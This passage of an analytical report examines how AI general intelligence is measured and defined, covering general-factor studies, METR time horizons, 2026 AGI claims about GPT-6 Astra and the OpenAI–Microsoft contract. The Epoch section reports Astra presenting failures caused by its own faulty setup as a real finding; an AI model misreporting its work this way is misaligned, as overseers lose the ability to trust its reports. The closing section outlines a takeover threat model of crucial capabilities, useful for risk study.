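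Ilić and Gignac found that all the tests they analyzed correlated positively across AI models, at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, against 40 to 50% in human studies. Part of this gap comes from the length of the tests. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests give more reliable scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also fairly alike, since all of them used text and none measured spatial ability. But Ilić and Gignac note that the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, which are also alike, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

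The researchers expected four broad abilities under the general factor, as CHC theory would predict, but that model produced impossible values, such as negative variances. The version that fitted had only one narrower factor under the general one, which combined knowledge with reading. This suggests that the human arrangement of abilities doesn't carry over to AI models. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers used their own judgment to match benchmarks to abilities, for example by counting two high-school history exams as reading tests.

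*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) later analyzed 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks and also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer's own study also takes release dates into account. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. Among the 19 models with results on all five main benchmarks, the first principal component, which is closely related to a general factor, explained 90% of the variance. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which inflates this figure. When Krakauer instead measured how far each model was above or below the score predicted from its release date, the share fell to 77%.

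| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Even if the tests are unrelated, the first component has to explain at least 20% of the variance with five tests and at least about 8% with 12.

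The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop between two periods in the share of variance explained by the first component. It explained 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the next six months. He attributes the drop to laboratories starting to specialize, for example in models that reason at length before answering. The figure for the newest models is 64%, but it is based on four models and four tests. Krakauer says the samples are too small for firm conclusions. The general factor passed his significance tests in both periods, but a second factor never did.

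Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he subtracted the first component from the 19 models' scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If we rewrite a student's five marks as distances from their average, the distances add up to zero, so a mark above the average requires another below it. With five tests of about equal weight, the leftover correlations will average roughly −0.25 whether or not there are any trade-offs. The pattern among these correlations is more informative, as competition mathematics went with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic went with programming. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, all ten correlations were positive, so a model that was good for its date on one benchmark was usually good for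 its date on the others.

### Ability or training scale?

A general factor will appear in almost any group whose members have had very different amounts of training. If children aged five to fifteen take the same tests of spelling, arithmetic and geography, their scores will correlate strongly, mostly because the older ones have had more schooling.

Models show a similar pattern. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Squaring this shows that 29% of the variation in general scores is associated with size. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly beyond about 30 billion. Training scale also includes the amount and quality of the text a model learns from. Removing the time trend, as Krakauer did, doesn't remove these differences, because laboratories that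 release models in the same month may have very different budgets.

Researchers could separate the explanations by training many models of the same size, with the same amount of computation, on different mixtures of text. If the models that did best at mathematics also tended to do best at law, training scale couldn't be the reason. None of the three studies did this, because they all analyzed existing scores. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

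An ability that comes from more training is still an ability, just as the older children really can spell. But it is doubtful that improving one ability would improve the rest, since extra spelling lessons wouldn't teach a child geography.

A general factor is also compatible with very uneven abilities. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% in mathematics and 1%, 2% and 3% in long-term memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but all three models are competent at mathematics and have almost no long-term memory. A single score therefore loses little information when used to rank these models against each other, but much more when used to compare them with people.

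### Problems with human baselines

Comparing models with people also requires good data about people. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and colleagues that found widespread faults in the human scores AI researchers use as baselines. Many samples were small or consisted of whoever was available. In some studies, people and models answered different questions, so the model could look better because it got an easier set. Many studies also didn't report the uncertainty in their human scores. If eight out of ten people answer a question correctly, the success rate in the population they came from could plausibly be between about 44% and 97%. A model that scores 85% on such questions may be better or worse than that population.

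Human baselines also go out of date quickly. When models approach full marks, researchers switch to a harder benchmark, and the old human score doesn't show how well people would do on the new questions. Romero and colleagues propose attaching human scores to levels of difficulty instead, so that researchers could reuse them.

### A scale for the whole world population

Their result is a human-normed scale, whose levels depend on the share of people who succeed. They built it in five steps:

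1. They collected written questions with known human success rates from five sources: the PISA and TIMSS school assessments, the ICAR collection of reasoning tests, the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, a set of questions that researchers designed for language models.
2. A language model rated how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, from 0 to 5.
3. Language models estimated what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. They received the question, the success rate in the original sample and a description of who was in it. For instance, 19% of the PISA sample of 15-year-olds could work out a man's walking speed from his footprints. The models had to adjust for people who had never studied the subject, had forgotten it, or were too young or ill to answer.
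4. The researchers converted each share into a level.
5. They worked out, for each ability, how quickly the share of successful people falls as the rated demand goes up.

The formula for the level is:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that succeeds, and B is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With a base of 10, a question that 2% of people can answer has a level of −log₁₀(0.02), or about 1.7. At level 2, one person in 100 succeeds, and at level 3, one in 1,000.

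The earlier version of the scale assumed a base of 10 for everything. Step 5 gave very different bases:

| Ability | Base | Level of a question that 2% can answer | People who can do level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | 1.1 | 1 in 33 million |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 2.4 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 17 | About 1 in 3 |

"Level 5" had therefore meant something almost nobody could do for one ability and something quite ordinary for another, which is a good reason to calibrate scales before using them to profile a machine. The new bases are rough, though. No test of schoolchildren can confirm a rate of one in 33 million, and for social cognition, people did better on questions with higher ratings, probably because there were too few of them.

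Romero and colleagues report that, once the scales are comparable, current AI is further above people in knowledge than in the other abilities. This is plausible for systems that learn from much of the internet, but the paper gives no scores for individual systems to support it.

To check the extrapolation, the researchers gave the language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as older people or one country, and had them predict the rate for the full sample. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA and 12 to 16 on TIMSS. Using the subgroup's unadjusted rate as the prediction gives an error of about 7 points on ICAR and about 13 on TIMSS, so the models clearly improved the estimate on ICAR but helped very little or made it worse on TIMSS.

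The TIMSS results also varied by culture. The models' predictions correlated with the real success rates at about 0.59 for a group of mainly Western countries, including the United States, England and Australia, but at only about 0.02 for another group, including Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Most of the world's population lives outside the countries where the method worked best. Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so there are no real success rates to compare the world estimates with.

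Romero and colleagues argue that letting a language model set the scale for measuring language models is not circular, because one can define a unit by the average human foot and then use it to measure feet. But finding that average requires measuring people's feet, whereas here a language model guesses the human figures. The reference group is the whole world population, including babies and people with dementia. As the researchers acknowledge, this makes "human level" easier to reach than it would be if the group were healthy, educated adults.

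### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses a simpler human scale, based on how long a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the evaluators run each model about eight times on each task and time human experts on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model has a horizon of five hours and each doubling of human time halves its odds of success, it would succeed on about 67% of tasks that take people two and a half hours and about 33% of tasks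 that take ten. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not the model, which might finish in minutes.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later and reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low.

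The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the model could already do nearly all the tasks, and that the evaluators had often guessed how long the longest ones take people instead of measuring it. METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of these take people eight hours or more. Much stronger models have appeared since. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure".

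Differences among people also affect the result. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the timed experts were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as people typically differ. A 12-hour horizon could become 5 or 28 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the speed of progress is better established than any particular horizon. The doubling time may be less stable if METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, which the published data couldn't rule out.

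Tasks that take people longer also aren't always harder for machines. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is close to what METR assumed.

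The time horizon mainly leaves out work whose quality a computer can't check. Most of the tasks involve software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the graph often imply a much broader claim, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The November update added some open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on them. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon also uses a 50% success rate, which is convenient for drawing a curve but would be unacceptable in many jobs.

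### Matching ability profiles to jobs

A time horizon is a single number, so an employer can't learn from it which parts of a job a system would do well. Prunty and colleagues tried to answer that question in August 2026 by describing systems and jobs in terms of the same abilities.

The researchers began with 18 abilities and had two language models rate how much of each ability 19,535 benchmark questions require. They dropped two abilities, attention and remembering to do things later, because the two models' ratings didn't agree. They merged the remaining 16 into eight because many questions required the same combinations. A statistical model then estimated the levels of six Google and OpenAI systems on the eight abilities from the questions each system got right and wrong. The systems included Gemini 3.1 Pro and several smaller or older models.

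For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees in six kinds of work picked the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, they chose the five abilities it needs most and divided 100 points among them. A system's suitability for an activity is the geometric mean of its ability levels, weighted by these points. If planning and language matter equally, a system with levels of 4 in planning and 16 in language gets a suitability of 8. Fourati used an average from the same family.

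All six systems were strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. As the example of the forgetful mathematicians suggests, models can differ greatly in overall level and still be uneven in the same way. Exactly how uneven they are is uncertain, because level 4 in one ability may not be as hard as level 4 in another. Also, most of the questions were text, which gives little information about perception or long-term planning.

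Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport, and the order of the others changed little. Most activities drew on the same core of knowledge, planning, memory and language. An employer choosing among these six systems would therefore have picked the same one using only an overall score. The profiles are more useful for choosing which work to give a system. Research, administration and data analysis ranked as the best candidates when suitability was combined with importance to the job.

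The suitability scores compare systems and activities but don't give the probability that a system will do a task properly. Prunty and colleagues tested their statistical method on 20 simulated systems and recovered most of the true profiles, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the method. They haven't yet compared the scores with results in real workplaces.

The employees also described what their work demands of a person. In programming, for example, Prunty and colleagues say that people rely heavily on planning and practiced routines, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. A system that plans badly might look unsuitable but still write good code. The researchers conclude that only results from actual use can show where human descriptions of a job mislead employers about machines.

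## How the verdict on one system changes with the definition

A capability profile alone doesn't determine whether a system is AGI, because someone has to decide which abilities count and how high each one must be. In 2026, four academics, the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia all suggested that AGI had arrived, while others who looked at the same or similar systems disagreed. There was a similar disagreement in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early language model. Aguilera Briones recalls that people largely agreed about what that model had done but not about whether it counted as general intelligence.

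### The case that AGI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued that the answer is yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from a common informal definition, quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, by which AGI must be able to handle "almost all cognitive tasks" within human reach. They think no sharp boundary separates systems that have general intelligence from those that lack it, so any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But people can still recognize clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

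They also want machines to face the same standard as people. We judge whether a new colleague understands her work by what she says and which problems she can solve, not by looking inside her head, and we become more confident as the evidence builds up. In a University of California article about the comment, Johnson lists four things that they say general intelligence doesn't require: perfection, mastery of every field, human-like methods, and superhuman abilities. No person is perfect or has mastered every field, so it would be unfair to demand either from a machine.

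Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers:

1. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, which was more often than they did so for the actual humans.
2. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
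3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and few people ever reach the third. The evidence from the second tier is better than the evidence from the first. A machine can't be more human than a person, so the 73% figure suggests the judges had a poor idea of how people write.

Chen and colleagues spend much of the comment answering objections. One is that a system without a body can't have general intelligence. They call this "an anthropocentric bias" that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would credit intelligence to an alien who spoke to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Another objection is that language models have no goals of their own and act only when a user gives them a task. Chen and colleagues agree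 but think intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

They also dismiss the complaint that language models need far more data than children do. They write that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. Chollet's definition equates intelligence with efficient learning, so it implies that the faster learner is more intelligent. On this point, the two sides agree on the facts about language models and disagree only about the definition of intelligence.

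### Does the argument break its own rule?

In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by human tasks and then accuse their critics of human-centered bias. Some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, such as parking a car in a tight space. An alien who could only talk by radio might be very intelligent, but it couldn't do those tasks, so it might not meet Chen and colleagues' definition.

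Will Conner adds that the alien and Hawking examples might show that *intelligence* doesn't need a working body, but the comment is about *general* intelligence, which could need more. Hawking also had a body and pursued his own goals. Conner thinks the serious argument for embodiment is that a general intelligence must get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, as molluscs do, which doesn't require a human body.

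Chen and colleagues' best available answer is the distinction they draw, as Johnson reports, between what intelligence requires and what people happen to have because of how they evolved. On this reading, human abilities show roughly how broad a general intelligence has to be, but they aren't a checklist. The word "almost" in "almost all cognitive tasks" then allows a system to fail some tasks, including those that need a body.

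This deals with Story's objection, but someone now has to say which human abilities a system may lack, and a few clear cases don't help much with that. For example, *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory on its ten-ability test and treats this gap as one reason why GPT-5 isn't AGI. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares such gaps to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doesn't think that people who have it lack general intelligence. Both positions are reasonable, but they disagree about whether missing this ability rules out general intelligence.

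### Does it matter how the answers are produced?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behavior alone. In principle, a huge table could list a sensible reply to everything anyone might type. It would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks that knowing how a system produces its answers is legitimate evidence, just as a shopper who normally recognizes fruit at a glance should look harder after learning that someone has been making convincing fakes. Maudlin denies that this is a bias in favor of humans. He would find the same behavior more persuasive in a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved rather than been built by engineers.

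The table is a counterexample to any definition that mentions only outputs, including the informal one in the comment, but it is less informative about real systems. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only a tiny fraction of those strings make sense, no table could cover them, so a language model can't be answering new questions by looking them up in one. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example is about what intelligence means.

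His point about evidence holds even without the table, since language models may have seen a test's questions during training. That is a good reason to test them on new or altered problems, but it doesn't justify ignoring what they can do.

Vannacci (2026) goes further than Maudlin in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, arguing that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do. We can explain what language models do by the fact that engineers built them to predict text by statistical optimization. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to find behavior that this mechanism can't fully explain.

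That requirement seems too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of neurons, people would still be intelligent. The known mechanism also probably doesn't explain very much. Engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing which methods it learned. Neel Nanda had to examine the inside of a small network to discover that it added numbers by using rotations. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told the university that "we do not understand why we were successful".

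In the discussion under *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one reader complains that the comment asks no more of AI than of an individual person, although AI has vastly more memory, data and energy. The reader suggests comparing a machine with a human who uses the same energy and space, and likens current practice to firing a projectile from a cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. Today's models would probably fail by the reader's standard. That standard is useful for studying how efficient a design is, but an employer who wants to know whether a machine can do a job has little reason to care how much data it was trained on.

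Another reader says general intelligence requires the ability to choose goals, because a truly new situation doesn't come with a task. A reply on the same page says that whether a model chooses its own goals is partly a product decision. Companies want predictable models, so they avoid giving them their own goals, but some researchers have built agents that set goals for themselves.

On his blog, Brian Leiter gives an example of something models do badly. Legal scholars have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter thinks this is because judges often have reasons, such as views on social policy, that they leave out of their written opinions, so those reasons are missing from the text a model learns from. One reader replies that this is ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. Under a definition based on human tasks, the distinction hardly matters, because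 judging cases is one of those tasks.

*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the comment, objects to the question itself. It argues that human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another.

### GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Headlines such as Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* left out much of the hedging.

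Jensen Huang of Nvidia was more direct, as *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported five days later. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with another 400,000 on the way. This was Huang's second such announcement of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He has a commercial interest in the claim, which doesn't make it wrong, but it is hard to tell what definition he used, if any.

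The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, made the same complaint about both men and then looked for evidence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. The paper states that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

Astra's results were very uneven. It scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, it scored 72.6%. OpenAI says it took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, versus about 75 for an earlier model that scored 65.7%. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks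 into one number. On the software version it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Astra also got two quite different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games on which the best models had scored below 1% in March. It scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Playing without the adapter is a little like playing chess and forgetting your plan after every move.

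The lower score is better for ranking models from different companies, because the models all play under the same conditions. The higher score seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people keep their plans in mind between moves. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

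Many of the proposed tests have no result for Astra. The AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. Other proposals in its review include sending a robot to university, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nilsson's employment test. When Marcus responded to Huang, he referred to a list of ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had suggested. They proposed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

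The verdict also depends on what counts as one system. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the Astra launch, but a more capable internal model had found it, and Astra only helped to formalize and verify it. The AGI Society therefore treats the proof as relevant to what OpenAI can build but not as an ability Astra has demonstrated. A company with several specialized models might have every ability a definition requires even though no single model has them all.

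Not all opinions were based on benchmarks. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though it did them faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. In the same article, the AI researcher Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet, or use vast computing power to answer simple questions.

### Work that an employer would accept

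In October 2026, Epoch AI published a different kind of test, of whether models could do the work of its own staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch's researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, using a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

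Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones, and because Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if a person had handed it in.

Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A person with some research experience would probably have suspected the setup first. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that call for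 judgment.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index.

Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the tasks that AI can do leaves the ones it fails, so the result is weaker evidence about how much of the researchers' work AI can do. It is still good evidence that these models could not replace Epoch's researchers.

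Epoch's standard is also a demanding human reference point. Most well-educated adults would presumably fail some of the same tasks, since they have never planned an AI experiment or designed a chart for publication. On one task, two of the Claude models would pass by a lower standard, because they analyzed a data center as well as Epoch would expect from a contractor, though not as well as it expects from an employee.

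In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who writes about the use of AI at work, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs. He concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI by this definition. In his experience, it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and these weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

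### Scoring the definitions themselves

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones sorted definitions of machine intelligence into five families by what each counts as an achievement, and scored an example from each family on five criteria. The scores measure how well each example would work as a public standard that independent judges could apply, not whether it captures the true nature of intelligence. The table's last column gives the verdict on the systems that sources from 2024 and 2025 evaluated.

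| What counts | Can be tested | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
| Replacing workers (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Place on a scale ("Levels of AGI") | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
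| Profile of human abilities (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

A sixth position rejects any single threshold, because people value different abilities and want different futures. It gives no verdict.

The system qualifies only under the family of definitions with the lowest scores. Aguilera Briones explains that a claim based on beating people at tasks is only as general as the tasks, which are usually chosen by the person making the claim. A defender of such claims could answer that the stricter definitions require too much, since a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do is general enough. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for choosing one definition over another, but thinks people should make it openly.

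The main limitation of the exercise is that one person selected the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave all the scores. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and says that other people need to repeat the scoring before anyone can call the framework validated. The first row is also a problem because it scores Aguilera Briones's own reconstruction of a common view, while the other four score published definitions. It is easy to give low marks to a position that nobody has written down carefully.

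The *Nature* comment would probably score higher than that row for being explicit about autonomy, which counts in a definition's favor under the framework whichever side the definition takes. Chen and colleagues say outright that a system can be generally intelligent without goals of its own. They also reject exact thresholds on principle, so the comment would score lower on testability.

The claims made in 2026 show a similar spread:

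| Definition | Applied to | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all human cognitive tasks, judged by behavior (Chen and colleagues) | Leading models in early 2026 | Yes |
| Open-ended ability gained by mastering language (Agüera y Arcas) | Language models since the first large ones | Yes |
| Most experts' level at most intellectual tasks on a computer (Mollick) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Almost |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | GPT-6 Astra | Undecided, because nobody has tested it on most kinds of work |
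| Learning as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | GPT-6 Astra | Undecided, despite a nearly perfect score in one setup |
| Learning from much less data and computing power (Bach) | Current models | No |

Some of the differences in this second table could be due to the models, since the rows don't all cover the same one. But differences between models can't explain the contrast between the two undecided verdicts on Astra and Huang's declaration, or the differences in the first table, where the evidence was the same throughout.

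### Forecasts that depend on the wording

Wording also affects predictions. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which experts estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. The median for the full automation of labor was 2116.

These forecasts predate the models described above, so they don't show what experts expect now, but the 69-year gap between them is still informative. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The two dates should therefore be close together, unless the experts were also allowing time for employers to adopt the machines. More likely, the experts pictured different things when they read the two phrases. "Every task" may suggest a long list of separate exercises, while "labor" suggests surgeons,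 plumbers and judges. Two people with identical views about the technology could therefore have forecast "human-level AI" 69 years apart, depending on which phrase they used to define it.

### What the word was worth to OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, the definition of AGI also mattered legally and financially. OpenAI's charter centers the company's mission on AGI. In the 2018 text, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Whether that promise applies depends on what counts as AGI. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" leaves open which jobs to include and how to judge quality and cost. Aguilera Briones adds that OpenAI wrote the definition and can revise it.

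OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied specific rights and payments to the term "AGI". Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts verified that AGI existed. Willison (2026), a programmer who traced the changing clauses on his blog, quotes the procedure, in which OpenAI would first declare AGI and the panel would then check the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

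OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to favor a low threshold, and Microsoft had a reason to favor a high one. The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, which would gain if AGI were declared. But experts need a definition to verify AGI, and this section's examples suggest that a panel of Chen, Marcus, Chollet and Maudlin would have had trouble agreeing on one. In February 2026, the two companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

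Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the link between AGI and the payments. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Accountants can check fixed dates and a cap without deciding what intelligence is. When Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" that September, he could point out that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract.

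## Whether unlike profiles are more dangerous

OpenAI and Microsoft could simply take AGI out of their contract, but governments have a harder decision about when to impose strict rules on AI. A government that waits for human-level AI is assuming that AI below that level can't do the worst kinds of damage. According to Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, this assumption is mistaken. If progress stays as uneven as it has been, the first society-wide risks should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

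### The necessary-abilities argument

A system can do a particular harm if it has every ability the harm requires, each at the required level, however bad it is at everything else. So a machine's lack of some human ability is reassuring only if the harm requires that ability.

Suppose a harm requires two abilities, hacking and planning, each at a level of at least 80 out of 100. One system scores 95 and 90 on those two and 10 on each of eight others. A second system scores 75 on all ten. Only the first can do the harm, although its average is 26.5 and the second system's is 75. An official who used average scores to decide which system to monitor would choose the second.

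The same numbers also show what the argument leaves open. Ten abilities make 45 possible pairs. Suppose that for each pair there is a harm that requires both abilities at 80:

| System | Average | Harms it can do, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 and 90 on two abilities, 10 on the other eight | 26.5 | 1 |
| 75 on all ten | 75 | 0 |
| 80 on all ten | 80 | 45 |

The uneven system becomes dangerous first, but in only one way. The even system is harmless until it improves by five points, and then it can do everything on the list. The argument therefore proves that a system can be dangerous long before it matches people overall, but not that uneven systems are more dangerous than even ones.

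In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) made a version of this argument about superintelligence. Researchers worry about superintelligence because it would have the abilities needed to take over the world, so Sotala argues that they should worry just as much about a "dumb" system that had only those abilities. He calls them crucial capabilities and focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but expects there are others nobody knows about yet. The argument also holds if intelligence isn't a single quantity, which some people give as a reason to dismiss superintelligence. Even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that it isn't, a dangerous system would only need to be far ahead in the crucial capabilities.

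It is hard to say which abilities a machine would need to cause a particular harm, because it may not need the ones that people use. Kasparov probably had better intuition about chess positions than Deep Blue, which won by searching through far more moves. An observer in 1990 who said a machine would need intuition to beat the world champion would have been wrong. Go programs later beat the best human players despite a weakness that ordinary players could exploit once they knew about it.

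A model's users and tools can also supply abilities it lacks. A user may be able to handle a test tube when the model can't, and a notes file may store information that the model would otherwise lose between sessions. So it makes more sense to apply the argument to a model together with its users and tools than to the model alone.

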